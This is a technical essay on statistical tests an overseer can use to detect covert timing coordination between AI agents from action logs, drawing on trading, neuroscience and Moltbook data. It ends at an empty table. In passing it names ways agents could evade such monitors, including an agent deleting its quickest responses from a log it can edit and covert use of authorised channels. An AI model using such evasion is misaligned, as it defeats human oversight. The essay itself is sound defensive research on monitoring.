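Using the trader's exponential formula anyway would cause false alarms. With an average gap of 30 minutes, it gives a p-value of 0.095 for a three-minute wait, close to the correct value of 0.1, but 0.63 for a 30-minute wait, when the correct value is 1. All the p-values are too small, and Fisher's method adds up the errors. After 50 triggers, a combined test at the 5% level would flag about half of the agents unconnected to the triggers.

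The overseer should instead count how often B does something unusual at its first wake-up after A acts, and ignore the minutes between wake-ups. Suppose B normally changes a bid at one wake-up in 20. A opens a confidential file on ten occasions, each in a different half-hour, and B changes a bid at the next wake-up on four of them. If the wake-ups are independent, the probability of four or more such changes by chance is about 0.001. The evidence would be stronger if B changed bids on the contracts A had read about.

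Real heartbeats don't always follow their schedule. OpenClaw postpones a wake-up if the agent is busy and can skip one if no task is due. An outside event can wake the agent immediately or wait for the next scheduled time, and a manual wake-up runs every agent that has a heartbeat at once. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a scheduler that never interrupts a task, so a long task delays the next wake-up. The overseer therefore needs to know when each wake-up happened and what caused it. If the trigger woke B through an authorised route, the system is working as intended when B responds quickly.

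The overseer also needs a record of the times B woke and did nothing. OpenClaw's chat history hides these, although the underlying transcript may still contain them. An overseer who relied on the chat history would think B acted almost every time it woke, and would miss that it acted more often after the triggers.

The way a system wakes its agents can affect how much they do as well as when. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used agents to simulate email traffic in real organisations. When a scheduler woke all the agents together at fixed intervals, the agents sent far too many messages. Letting each agent decide when to check its mail next reduced the excess, though the daily rhythm still didn't match that of real people. If an agent finds something to do at every wake-up, an overseer can learn little from the timing of its actions unless the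 test looks for a specific and unusual action.

### What the log has to record

The log should record each action's agent, type, start and end times, and the file, account or other resource involved. The overseer would usually measure from the end of agent A's triggering action, when A has the contents of the file, to the start of agent B's response, when B has decided to act.

The start time of a tool call can be ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues found that in Codex, the time from request to result was on average 1.1 seconds longer than the tool's running time. For 1% of calls the difference was at least 10 seconds, perhaps because some commands needed approval. If B asks to send a payment and a person approves it 10 seconds later, the time of the request shows better when B reacted.

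The log should also include failed attempts. If B tries to open a file and the system refuses, that attempt may be the response the overseer is looking for. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of data from the CME futures exchange, explains that a public market feed leaves out failed attempts to trade, so researchers can't see who lost a race. The feed also can't show whether two trades came close together because one trader reacted to the other, because both reacted to the same news, or because the exchange processed them in a batch. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need the time each order entered the exchange.

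Much of this information is already available. Zhu and colleagues report that Claude Code and Codex keep a timestamped log of every event by default, although the reasoning in it is encrypted. When Chang and colleagues couldn't change an agent's code, they recorded start and end times by intercepting the traffic between the agent and its models and tools.

OpenTelemetry's standards for agent logs keep changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.41 required each tool record's name to include the tool's name and split records of agent calls into two types. An overseer who upgraded halfway through a test might count different events before and after the upgrade. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, advises users to track the version they adopt.

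Recording which agent took each action needs particular care. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, requires a conversation identifier and an agent name in each record, and tells users to give every agent in a group a unique name. If two agents share a name, their actions merge into one stream that looks busier than either agent is. TinyFish points out in a commentary that the standard fields identify the software but not the person who authorised it to act. The overseer also needs this information to tell whether the coordination was covert.

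A constant difference between two computers' clocks doesn't cause false alarms for unrelated agents, because shifting random times by a fixed amount leaves them random. But it can hide a real link or make it appear reversed. If agent B reacts 5 seconds after agent A and B's clock is 6 seconds slow, the log will place B's action one second before A's. The test will skip that action and time B's next one, and an overseer who tests the opposite direction may conclude that A is reacting to B.

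Small clock errors matter much less for agents than for traders. *On lead-lag estimation of non-synchronously observed point processes* (2026) examines quotes for the same share on two exchanges about 0.1 milliseconds apart at the speed of light. Reporting delays in that data vary so much that they are hard to distinguish from real reactions. For agents that take seconds to react, an error of a few milliseconds is negligible.

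Batching can cause false alarms. Suppose a system saves its records every 10 seconds and stamps them all with the time of saving. A trigger and a response in the same batch then appear simultaneous, which gives a p-value of zero and makes Fisher's statistic infinite. If responses come once a minute, an unrelated one will land in the trigger's batch 15% of the time. The overseer can treat the wait between trigger and response in these cases as the full 10 seconds, for a p-value of 0.15, but then even an instant reaction won't look suspicious. *Public Trader Identity* (2026) has the same limitation because it uses a price feed sampled every ten seconds, which cannot rule out reactions that take less than a second. Batching is harmless if each record keeps the time of the original event.

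Duplicate records can make the p-value too large or too small. If each of B's actions leaves three lines in the log, B seems to act three times as often as it does, and short waits get p-values about three times too large. If each trigger leaves three lines, Fisher's method counts one coincidence three times, as it would with a cluster of dark fills. In market data, one large order can appear as several trades with the same timestamp, so Noble and colleagues merged such trades into one.

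Missing records do less harm if they are missing at random. If the log loses half of B's actions at random, the ordinary gaps and the waits after triggers both get longer, so the p-values stay correct, but the test will miss about half of B's reactions. The results are misleading if the log is more complete after a trigger than before it, for example because opening a sensitive file switches on detailed logging. If the log normally loses half of B's actions but none after a trigger, B's average gap will look twice as long as it is, and short waits will get p-values half as large as they should. An agent with permission to edit the log could also hide its reactions by deleting its quickest responses.

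## Estimating how often agents act by chance

In the market test, Zovko assumed that lit prints follow a Poisson process, at least over a few trades at a time. AI agents wake on schedules, work through lists and wait for people, so we have little reason to expect their actions to follow one, and the available data suggest that many agents' actions are far from Poisson. The departure matters little when judging one very short wait, but a lot when combining the waits after many triggers.

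### Do agents act at random?

The most direct test comes from Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 40 days of posts and comments and selected the 100 most active agents that were still active near the end. They pooled the 545,833 intervals between each agent's consecutive actions and compared them with the exponential distribution expected from a Poisson process.

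The model fit the data very poorly. There were too many very short intervals, with 26.1% under a second, and too many very long ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D, is the largest difference, at any length, between the share of intervals shorter than that length in the data and in the model. D was 0.42, and with this many intervals, about 0.002 would be enough to reject the model. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the agents act in rapid bursts separated by idle periods, and they list coordination, batching and scripts among the possible causes.

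Pooling weakens this conclusion, because agents act at different rates, and a mixture of Poisson processes with different rates does not have exponential intervals. Suppose that two agents act as perfect Poisson processes, one averaging an action every second and the other every 100 seconds, and that we pool equal numbers of intervals from both. The average interval is 50.5 seconds. In an exponential distribution with that average, 2% of intervals would be shorter than one second, but 32% of the pooled intervals are. D is 0.44, slightly worse than on Moltbook, even though the two agents act independently.

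The most active of the 100 agents provides better evidence of bursts. It performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. A Poisson process with that median would produce as many actions in about 17 minutes, so unless the agent did all its work in a single session of about that length, it worked in bursts. Zerhoudi and colleagues also classify 99 of the 100 agents as irregular, but they apply that label to any agent whose intervals have a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.7 or more. A purely random agent has a coefficient of 1, so the label excludes agents that act at regular intervals but does not separate random agents from bursty ones.

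Even if every agent failed the test separately, this would only show that each agent's actions depend on its own earlier actions, or that its rate of acting changes. An agent that replies to ten posts in a row and then goes idle fails without coordinating with anybody. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found signs of coordination on Moltbook by comparing accounts with each other. Four accounts commented on the same posts, typically 12 seconds apart.

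### Agents on a schedule

Li calculated the coefficient of variation for each of 9,838 Moltbook authors with at least five posts over the platform's first fourteen days. The coefficient was below 0.5 for 15.3% of them, between 0.5 and 1 for 29.9%, and above 1 for 54.8%. The median was 1.08, so a typical author scored close to a random agent, but many were much more regular or much more bursty.

Li takes low scores as a sign that an agent runs on its heartbeat, and high scores as a sign that a person is prompting it. Individual scores are less reliable than this implies, because five posts give only four intervals. With four intervals, an agent that posts at random scores below 0.5 between 13% and 20% of the time, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. Some of the authors who appear regular may therefore have posted at random.

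A perfectly regular agent can also get a high score if its schedule changes. Li gives Moltbook's heartbeat interval as at least four hours, while Zerhoudi and colleagues give it as 30 minutes. Both figures can be right, because the latter group found from archived copies of the platform's instruction file that the interval changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February 2026. Li's data run to 10 February and cover both settings. An agent that posted at every wake-up, for two days on the old schedule and five on the new one, would have an average interval of 40 minutes and a coefficient of variation of 1.1.

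A platform shutdown in the middle of the data would also have made regular agents look irregular. Li says it lasted 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for ten days, with one 44-hour interruption, would score 1.17. The method as Li describes it removes intervals under a second but does not adjust for the shutdown. Over three-day windows the agents looked more regular, with 47.9% of them scoring below 0.5 just after the restart and 39.3% a few days later. Short records produce more low scores by chance, but many agents probably kept to a schedule for days at a time.

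The overseer should use the log to measure how often an agent acts, because the interval in the agent's settings is a poor guide. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week and scheduled each to wake every 20 minutes. That schedule would give 504 sessions per agent, but they report about 400. Some sessions ran into server or rate limits, and they restarted these by hand, occasionally at a different frequency. Written limits can be just as misleading. From 31 January, Moltbook's instructions allowed 100 comments a day with 20 seconds between them, but one agent's median interval was 0.012 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with those limits.

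The measurement can also go out of date suddenly. On 8 February Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from about 33 to 4. Around 1 March it rewrote the heartbeat instructions to tell agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts across the platform fell by 48%. Other things changed on Moltbook in those weeks, so the instructions may not explain the whole drop, but an overseer still using the old rate would have greatly overestimated how active agents were.

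### Requests to language models

Moltbook is unusual, and agents working in a company may behave differently. Several firms have released records of when requests reached their language models. An agent needs a model call for almost every step, so these records give a rough idea of how agent activity is spread over time. But they also include chatbot requests from people, and their timestamps mark when the model received a request, which is before the agent acts.

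BurstGPT, an early public record of this kind, covers requests to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes 213 days of these requests. The intervals between requests fit a Gamma distribution, a flexible family that includes the exponential, but their coefficient of variation changes sharply from one 20-minute window to the next.

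*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to models run by Alibaba. Traffic was often burstier than a Poisson process, and no single distribution fitted every model best. Traffic to the largest general-purpose model was bursty for two days and steadier later in the week. Traffic to a role-playing model stayed free of bursts all day, probably because people were typing the requests. Requests to reasoning models came close to a Poisson process.

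Xiang and colleagues traced most of the bursts to a few large customers. For one model, 29 of 2,412 customers sent 90% of the requests. These customers' request rates rose and fell, but each customer's burstiness stayed fairly stable. If agents behave similarly, an overseer could learn an agent's pattern from a long record and update only its rate from recent data.

Newer records show how demand varies within minutes and over a year. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.48 billion requests on a global marketplace for models and reports that fitting one distribution to each 20-minute window misses the bursts within it. For small models, the busiest 5% of seconds could carry 15% to 18% of an hour's requests. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) followed 6.12 billion requests from April 2025 to April 2026. Demand followed daily and weekly cycles and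 also drifted over the year. Many models got little traffic, and the lengths of successive intervals between requests were often correlated, which does not happen in a Poisson process with a constant rate.

All these records combine requests from many customers. Merging many independent streams produces something closer to a Poisson process than the individual streams are, so a single agent could be much more regular or much burstier than the totals suggest.

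### Why one short wait is still surprising

Suppose agent B changes a bid six times a day on average, and the overseer wants to know how often a change would occur within two minutes after an unrelated trigger. This happens only if the trigger falls in the two minutes before a bid change. Six of these two-minute windows cover at most 12 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so the probability is at most about 0.8%.

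This holds however B spaces its bids. If it changes one every four hours on the dot, the probability is 0.8%, and for a Poisson process it is almost the same. If B makes all six changes at once, the shaded parts overlap and the probability drops to about 0.1%. In general, for a background rate *r* and a short time *x*,

P(response within *x*) ≤ *rx*

For short waits, the trader's exponential formula gives almost exactly *rx*, so the test on a single wait still works. A p-value of 0.05 from that formula corresponds to a wait of 0.0513 times the average gap. Any steady background, whether a clock, a Poisson process or a series of bursts, produces a wait that short at most 5.13% of the time.

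The bound assumes that triggers occur independently of B's activity, so it can fail if they tend to fall in B's bursts. Suppose both agents work only during the same eight hours a day, and the overseer calculates B's rate over all 24. B's rate when triggers occur is then three times the estimate, and a test at the 5% level would flag about 14% of unrelated responses. The overseer also has to know *r*, and there is little data to estimate it from if the agent rarely acts.

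### Why the combined test goes wrong

Fisher's method uses all the p-values, so long waits affect the result as well as short ones. If B acts like a clock, the exponential formula makes all the p-values too small, as it did for the agent that wakes every half hour. Each harmless trigger then adds 2.47 to Fisher's statistic on average, when it should add 2. After 100 triggers the statistic averages 247, which is above the alarm threshold of 234 at the 5% level. The test would flag about 77% of clockwork agents that have no connection to the triggers.

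Bursts cause the opposite error. The chance that a random moment falls in a given gap is proportional to the gap's length, and on average half of that gap is still to come. If *m* is the average gap and CV the coefficient of variation, the average wait from a random moment is

*m*(1 + CV²)/2

This gives *m*/2 for a clock, *m* for a Poisson process, and 2.5*m* for a process with a coefficient of variation of 2. The table compares three agents that each act once every ten minutes on average.

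| How the agent acts | CV | Average wait after a random trigger | Average added to Fisher's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action every 10 minutes exactly | 0 | 5 minutes | 2.47 |
| Poisson process | 1 | 10 minutes | 2.00 |
| Five actions at once every 50 minutes | 2 | 25 minutes | 0.66 |

The third agent also runs on a perfect schedule, but it takes several actions each time it wakes. It would rarely cause a false alarm, and for the same reason the test would often miss real coordination. Suppose each genuine reaction comes soon enough to get a p-value of 0.01, which adds 9.2 to the statistic. About five such reactions among 100 triggers would typically be enough for an alarm with the Poisson agent, compared with about 20 with the bursty agent.

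The overseer can limit the false alarms without extra data by using *rx* as the p-value, where *x* is the observed wait, and capping it at 1. This p-value is exact for an agent that acts at regular intervals, like a clock. For any other steady background, small p-values occur no more often than they should. The combined test therefore raises false alarms at most 5% of the time, provided the triggers are far enough apart for the waits to be independent. However, the test misses more coordination, because the Poisson agent would now have to react to about ten of 100 triggers to raise an alarm.

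This does not help if the rate itself is wrong, and a wrong rate is a more serious problem than a wrong pattern. In the example of two agents that share working hours, if B follows a Poisson process during those hours and the exponential formula uses a rate three times too low, each harmless trigger adds about 3.7 to Fisher's statistic on average. Ten triggers therefore average 37, which is already above the alarm level of 31 for ten triggers. If B instead acts at regular intervals and the rate is correct, it takes more than 50 triggers for the average to exceed the alarm level.

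### Better estimates and the data they need

Zovko handles a changing rate by estimating it from recent activity. The relative error of the estimate is roughly the coefficient of variation of the gaps between actions, divided by the square root of the number of gaps. For a Poisson process, whose coefficient of variation is 1, five gaps give an error of about 45% and 100 gaps give about 10%. A share that trades once a second produces 100 gaps in under two minutes, but an agent that performs an action once an hour takes more than four days, by which time the rate may have changed. If the agent's coefficient of variation is 2, it needs 400 gaps for the same accuracy.

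If the rate follows a daily or weekly cycle, the overseer can compare each trigger with the same hour on earlier days. For an action that occurs about once an hour, 20 earlier working days supply about 20 examples, which gives an error of 22%. This works only if those days were otherwise similar. Like any method that only updates the average rate, it also cannot account for bursts within the hour. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* accepts the same limitation in software that decides how many servers to run. The software can measure only the average rate continuously and with little overhead, so nobody could keep a more detailed model's settings up to date.

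A Hawkes process models the bursts by making each event raise the chance of further ones for a while. *Transform Analysis for Hawkes Processes with Applications in Dark Pool Trading* gives two reasons why this suits dark pools: an investor who gets a fill may send more orders to the same pool, and fast traders who notice the fill may look for the rest of a large order. The events can be grouped into families. Founders arrive as a Poisson process, and each event, whether founder or child, may have children soon afterwards.

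For agents, the model can include the influence of one agent on another. If A and B are the two agents, B's rate at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ α₁e^(−β(*t* − *b*)) + Σ α₂e^(−β(*t* − *a*))

where the first sum runs over B's own earlier actions at times *b*, and the second over A's at times *a*. The constant μ is B's rate when nothing has happened recently, and β sets how fast the effects fade. B's own bursts show up in α₁. If α₂ is clearly above zero, B tends to act soon after A even when the model allows for those bursts.

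Suppose that B has a baseline rate of one action an hour, and that each action raises its rate by three an hour, with the increase fading over about ten minutes. Each action then leads directly to another half an action on average, so B's overall rate is two an hour. If B acts five minutes after a trigger, the overall rate gives a p-value of 0.15. The Hawkes model gives 0.08 if B had been idle for hours, but 0.24 if B had acted just before the trigger and was probably in the middle of a burst.

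Fitting the model takes much more data than estimating a simple rate. In *HawkesLLM*, Deng, Ye and Xie (2026) fitted one to the publication times of 248 news articles from five groups of outlets, and used it to choose which earlier texts a language model should see when it wrote the next one. Five groups have 25 possible influences on each other and themselves. Adding the five background rates and the speed of fading gives 31 numbers to estimate, with eight articles per number. Deng and colleagues added a penalty that pulls weak influences towards zero, which is sensible with so little data. Fifty agents would have 2,500 possible influences, so at eight events per number the overseer would need about 20,000 actions. A Hawkes process of this kind also cannot describe a clock, because an event can only make the next one more likely to come soon, whereas after a clock ticks, the next tick is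 a full interval away.

The overseer can use *time rescaling* to check whichever model they choose. This replaces the length of each gap between B's actions with the number of actions expected in that gap under the model. For example, if the expected rate is six actions an hour by day and one an hour at night, a ten-minute gap by day and a one-hour gap at night both become 1. If the model is right, the rescaled gaps are independent and follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The overseer can compare them with that distribution using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It is best to fit the model on one part of the log and check it on another, because a model usually matches the data it was fitted to better than new data.

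Six gaps are enough to show that a Poisson model doesn't fit an agent that acts at regular intervals, but subtler errors take more data to detect. With 100 gaps, the test can detect a D of about 0.14. Detecting a D of 0.05 takes about 740 gaps, which is a month of data for an action that happens once an hour. A model that passes the check on a few dozen gaps could therefore still be wrong enough to cause false alarms when the overseer combines many triggers. If the model passes on plenty of data, the overseer can rescale the waits after triggers in the same way and put them into the trader's formula.

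The overseer can also use the shaded strip directly, without a model. To judge a three-minute wait, they measure what share of the log lies within three minutes before one of B's actions. For an agent that wakes and acts every 30 minutes, that share is 10%, which is the correct p-value. For the agent that performs five actions every 50 minutes, the share for a ten-minute wait is 20%, whereas the exponential formula gives 63%. The overseer should leave out the periods just after real triggers, because otherwise they would count any covert reactions as background. They should also use only times that resemble those of the triggers, with the same working hours and instructions to the agent.

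This method works for both clocks and bursts, but actions in the same burst count as little more than one observation. Twenty separate bursts give an error of about 22%, and an agent with one burst a day needs three weeks to produce them. Moltbook never stayed the same for that long, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to its instruction files in 40 days, with at most 11 days between consecutive changes.

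An overseer who runs many copies of the same agent can shorten the wait by pooling their records. Copies often have different workloads, so the overseer should first divide each copy's gaps by that copy's average gap. Otherwise a mixture of steady agents will look like one bursty agent, as can happen in the pooled Moltbook data.

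## Telling coordination apart from shared causes

An overseer can get a false alarm even when they know exactly how often agent B acts, because the p-value assumes that A's triggers are unrelated to the timing of B's actions. This assumption fails if both agents respond to the same thing, such as a clock, a price feed, an outage or a new instruction. B will then follow A more often than expected by chance, even though no information passes between them.

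*Shared causes* of this kind are likely to be the main source of false alarms. Markets have them too, but agents have more, because many agents run on the same model, scheduler and instructions.

### Two clocks five seconds apart

Suppose A and B work for different teams and have no connection. Each wakes every 20 minutes, and B happens to wake five seconds after A. B's average gap is 1,200 seconds, so the trader's formula gives a five-second wait a p-value of about 0.004. The next two cycles give the same result. Fisher's method combines the three p-values into one of about 0.00001, from less than an hour of data. After a full day, the combined p-value is about 10⁻⁸⁹.

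These figures are wrong because the cycles are not independent. The offset between the two clocks is set once, and every later cycle repeats it. If the clocks started at unrelated moments, the probability that B always wakes within five seconds after A is 5/1,200, or about 0.004, and it is the same for three thousand cycles as for one. Even that may be too low, because people often schedule jobs on the hour or start a group of agents with a script that launches them a few seconds apart.

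A better model of B's waiting times would not fix this, because here A's triggers run on a clock too. For the agent that wakes every half hour, replacing the exponential formula with *t*/30 was enough because A's triggers came at random moments in that case.

Delays can help the overseer tell the two cases apart. Suppose a long task makes A wake seven minutes late. If B still wakes on time, the agents are probably following separate clocks. If B is also seven minutes late, something connects them, though it might only be a slow server they both use.

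### Feeds, outages and instructions

Agents that read the same feed often act within moments of each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that on Moltbook posts that received comments, the first comment came after a median of 55 seconds, and a tenth of first comments came within 6 seconds. Two agents that watch for new posts will therefore often comment on the same one within a minute of each other.

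Outages make agents fall silent together, which also creates coincidences. *A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony* (Agmon, 2012) gives an example with two neurons that each fire 10,000 times in 250 seconds. If they fired independently at a steady rate, about 400 pairs of firings would fall within half a millisecond of each other, give or take 20. If other cells silenced both neurons for a fifth of the recording, the same firings would be packed into 200 seconds, and the number of pairs expected by chance would rise to 500. An experimenter who counted 500 pairs and didn't account for the silence would wrongly conclude that the neurons were connected.

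By the same arithmetic, two agents that lose a fifth of their time to the same outage will show 25% more coincidences than expected from their average rates. The overseer can correct for this by removing the outage period from both logs, if somebody recorded it. An outage that affects only one tool may not appear in any record.

Restarts can synchronize agents that aren't coordinating. When Moltbook reopened in February after its shutdown, it had reset every agent's login token. Li gives conflicting accounts of who returned first. In one passage, Li writes that agents on a heartbeat resumed before people could reconnect theirs, but in another, that accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. In either case, agents with nothing in common but the shutdown started posting again at about the same time.

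A change of instructions can also look like coordination. Moltbook's agents regularly fetch a checklist from the site and follow it, so one edit can alter the behaviour of thousands of agents. On 14 February the site told agents to stop promoting cryptocurrency in its main community, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts about cryptocurrency there fell from about 24,000 a day to 4,200. On 25 February it introduced a puzzle that agents had to solve before a post became visible, and relaxed its rules on following other agents. Daily posts rose from about 12,000 to 32,000. Something else may explain part of this rise, as with the changes that followed Moltbook's other edits.

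Each agent picks up an edit to the instructions at its next check-in, so the new behaviour appears in one agent after another over several minutes or hours. In an action log, this could easily look as if the agents were copying each other. The overseer should record which version each agent fetched, and when.

Agents can make the same choice even when they haven't read the same news and their instructions haven't changed. Two copies of one model, given the same prompt and the same data, will often reach the same decision after a similar delay. All the posting examples in Moltbook's instructions used a community called "general", which ended up with 63% of all posts. Most of the posts there were automated cryptocurrency transactions, but Zerhoudi and colleagues think the examples also steered ordinary posts to it.

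Authorised teamwork is easier to account for if the overseer has a record of it. Suppose an orchestrator gives A and B related tasks at the same moment, and B usually finishes ten seconds after A. The overseer can treat the assignment as the shared cause and check whether B's timing depends on A's once both have their tasks. Deleting every action that follows an authorised message from the data would be risky, because agents could use the authorised channel to pass on unauthorised information.

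### Four accounts on Moltbook

Li linked four Moltbook accounts by their timing, and how strongly that timing suggests coordination depends heavily on what it is compared with. Together the accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of those in Li's initial sample. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts. The median gap between their comments on a shared post was 12 seconds, and 75.6% of the gaps were under a minute. Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts and that independent agents would not show such coordination by chance.

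The paper doesn't report how close together comments from independent agents would have been. Its methods section describes a comparison with the exponential distribution, but the paper doesn't give the result.

Almost all of the four accounts' comments with usable timestamps came on 5 February, when they made 118,199 between them. That is an average of about 1.4 a second, or 16 every 12 seconds, so a short wait between two of their comments is unremarkable. Their being on the same post still needs explaining, and the right comparison is with independent accounts that read the same feed.

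Zerhoudi and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of this comparison. Suppose that two unconnected accounts each comment on a new post after an exponentially distributed delay with a median of 55 seconds. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the gaps between their comments would also have a median of 55 seconds, and 53% of the gaps would be under a minute. In the week before 5 February, the median first comment came after 36 seconds, and using that delay instead raises the share to 68%.

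The observed 75.6% is not far above 68%, but half of the observed gaps were under 12 seconds, and the model predicts that only 14% to 21% would be. The four accounts acted closer together in time than the model predicts, but by much less than one might think from the 12-second figure alone.

The link looks stronger in a comparison based on the accounts' average delay. First comments come from whichever account is fastest, but Li reports that the four accounts took about 12 minutes on average to comment on a new post. If two accounts acted independently, with exponentially distributed delays averaging 12 minutes, only 8% of the gaps between their comments would be under a minute. However, a few very late comments could have inflated the average, and it covers all the posts the accounts commented on, not just the 877 they shared.

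Changing the background therefore moves the expected share from 8% to 68%. Li could have narrowed this range by measuring the gaps between other busy accounts on the same posts. One candidate, an account outside the group, made 8,337 comments in about ten hours on 5 February. The comparison group would have to come from the same day, because Moltbook also shortened its heartbeat that day.

The content of the comments gives mixed evidence. Li used numerical representations of the comments' meaning to measure how similar they were. Comments from the same account in the group had an average similarity of 0.157, compared with 0.258 for ordinary accounts. Li notes that this counts against a single operator, who might be expected to reuse material, and suggests either several operators or a deliberate effort to vary the text. But comments from two different accounts in the group had a similarity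 of 0.160, so they were about as similar as comments from the same account, which is what one would expect if all four accounts used the same generator.

Ownership records don't settle the matter either. Zerhoudi and colleagues say Moltbook had no bot farms, because 99.99% of the X accounts linked to agents controlled only one agent each. But 71% of those accounts had a default picture and no description, and one person could have registered several.

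Li attributes the comments to scripts run by people, who used the AI agents only as tools. If one script drove all four accounts, the script was the shared cause and no account was reacting to another. A timing test could help a platform find such a group, but the platform would be wrong to report the group as agents coordinating among themselves.

### Randomising only part of the timing

An overseer can allow for some shared causes without identifying them. The overseer scrambles the log in a way that keeps the shared rhythm but breaks any direct link between the agents, then checks whether the real log has more short waits than the scrambled versions.

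*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) describes a test that shifts one whole record in time against the other. The overseer counts how many of A's triggers B follows within, say, a minute, then moves B's log earlier or later by various amounts and counts again each time. If the agents are unconnected, the count at the real alignment should not stand out. Moving the log as a block preserves B's bursts and regular intervals. In simulations of unrelated records with strong patterns of their own, a standard test usually found a link. Harris's test found a link in 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs and in 869 of 1,000 linked pairs.

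The test gives a sensible p-value for the two clocks. Shifting B's log moves the offset through every value from zero to 20 minutes, and the offset is five seconds or less in about 0.4% of positions. The p-value is therefore about 0.004, however many cycles the log contains.

The guarantee requires one of the two logs to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. The log of an agent that works only in office hours isn't stationary. Sliding it by eight hours lines up the agent's working day with the other agent's night, so two agents that merely keep the same hours look linked. The overseer can keep the hours lined up by sliding the log by whole days. Twenty minutes divides evenly into a day, so this also preserves the five-second offset between the clocks, and the test finds nothing unusual.

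Shifting by whole days allows few shifts, because a log contains few whole days. In the version used in *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026), the end of the record wraps round to the beginning, and the smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of positions. A 30-day log shifted by whole days therefore can't give a p-value below 0.033. Harris's stricter rule needs at least 19 shifts in each direction for a test at the 5% level, which takes more than 38 days of B's log. Shorter shifts would provide more positions, but according to *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), very small ones leave slowly changing signals almost aligned, so the scrambled copies resemble the original too closely.

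Neuroscientists have another method for this problem. Two neurons may fire together because one drives the other or because both receive the same input. *Jitter* methods move each firing by a small random amount, which destroys precise timing but preserves slower changes in how active the neurons are. Amarasingham, Harrison and colleagues (2011), in *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling*, set out a version called interval jitter. Applied to agents, it works like this:

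1. Divide the log into windows of fixed length, such as ten minutes, without looking at when the agents acted.
2. Move each of B's actions to a random moment in its own window, and leave A's log alone.
3. Count how many of A's triggers B now follows within the chosen time.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of counts, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real count.

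The test takes the number of B's actions in each window as given and assumes that every arrangement of those actions within their windows is equally likely. It makes no assumption about why some windows are busier than others.

Suppose A opens a confidential file 20 times, each in a different ten-minute window, and B acts exactly once in each of those windows. If B usually acts once an hour, a test based on its hourly rate would raise an alarm. Jitter tests only whether B acted unusually soon after A within a window, not whether both were active in the same window. If A always opened the file at least 30 seconds before the window ended, a randomly placed action by B has a 5% chance of landing in the 30 seconds after the opening. Chance alone would produce one such case in 20 on average. Six would have a p-value of about 0.0003.

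The windows should be fixed in advance. Amarasingham and colleagues explain that centring a window on each action and moving the action within it is not a valid test. The real actions all sit exactly in the middle of their windows, so the real log differs systematically from the scrambled copies. *Spike centered jitter can mistake temporal structure* (2017) constructs examples in which this method produces too many false alarms.

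Moving each action separately breaks up bursts, which can cause false alarms. Amarasingham and colleagues simulated neurons that fired in groups of three, about 8 milliseconds apart. Interval jitter raised an alarm even when the two neurons had no extra coincidences. Pattern jitter, which moves each burst as a block, did not, and it detected real coincidences about as well. They also describe a stricter version for activity that rises or falls within a window. It allows a change of up to a chosen percentage and assumes the change that would produce the most coincidences.

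*Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations* likewise found that a widely used method of moving firings individually gave false positives, and that shifting all the firings in a trial together was the most robust of the six methods it compared.

The hardest choice is the length of the window. Agmon points out that a window that is too long makes shared changes in activity look like direct links, while scrambling within one that is too short leaves real links in place. In the brain, a length between these extremes often works. *Low-dimensional population dynamics in the brainstem gate REM sleep* uses 30-millisecond windows because connected neurons affect each other within a few milliseconds and many shared inputs change more slowly.

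AI agents may not have this middle ground. An agent might take half a minute to act on a covert message and just as long to act on a new price from a feed, in which case no window would separate the two effects. A ten-minute window removes the effect of shared working hours, but not the effect of the feed. It also flags the two clocks whose wake-ups are five seconds apart, because randomly placed wake-ups would rarely be that close.

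### Comparing responses to the same event

An overseer who knows what the shared event was and when it happened can test whether the agents are linked beyond their common response to it. Neuroscientists do this when they show an animal the same image many times. *Fixational Eye Movements Enhance the Precision of Visual Information* notes that a change of image makes all the recorded retinal cells fire together whether or not they are connected, and corrects for this by comparing the cells' responses across different showings.

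Suppose agents A and B both respond to 30 price changes, and B acts within two seconds after A in 15 cases. The overseer measures how long each agent took to respond to each change, then randomly pairs A's delays with B's delays from other changes and counts how often B would have acted within two seconds after A. If random pairings usually give about five such cases and almost never 15, the price feed alone doesn't explain how closely B follows A.

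Shuffling works only if the events are similar. A long announcement or a busy server slows both agents, so their delays would rise and fall together without any contact between them. The overseer can reduce the problem by pairing only events of similar length from similar times of day. Agmon adds that shuffling cannot correct for shared influences that never repeat or that nobody has noticed.

When events vary too much to pair, the overseer can measure the shared influences and subtract their estimated effect from both records before running a shift test. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) does this. In one application, the p-value was 0.0175 with the correction and about three times smaller without it, so skipping the correction would have considerably overstated the evidence for a link.

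The table gives the shared causes that can still produce false alarms under each method.

| Method | Two regular clocks | Same working hours | A feed both agents read |
|---|---|---|---|
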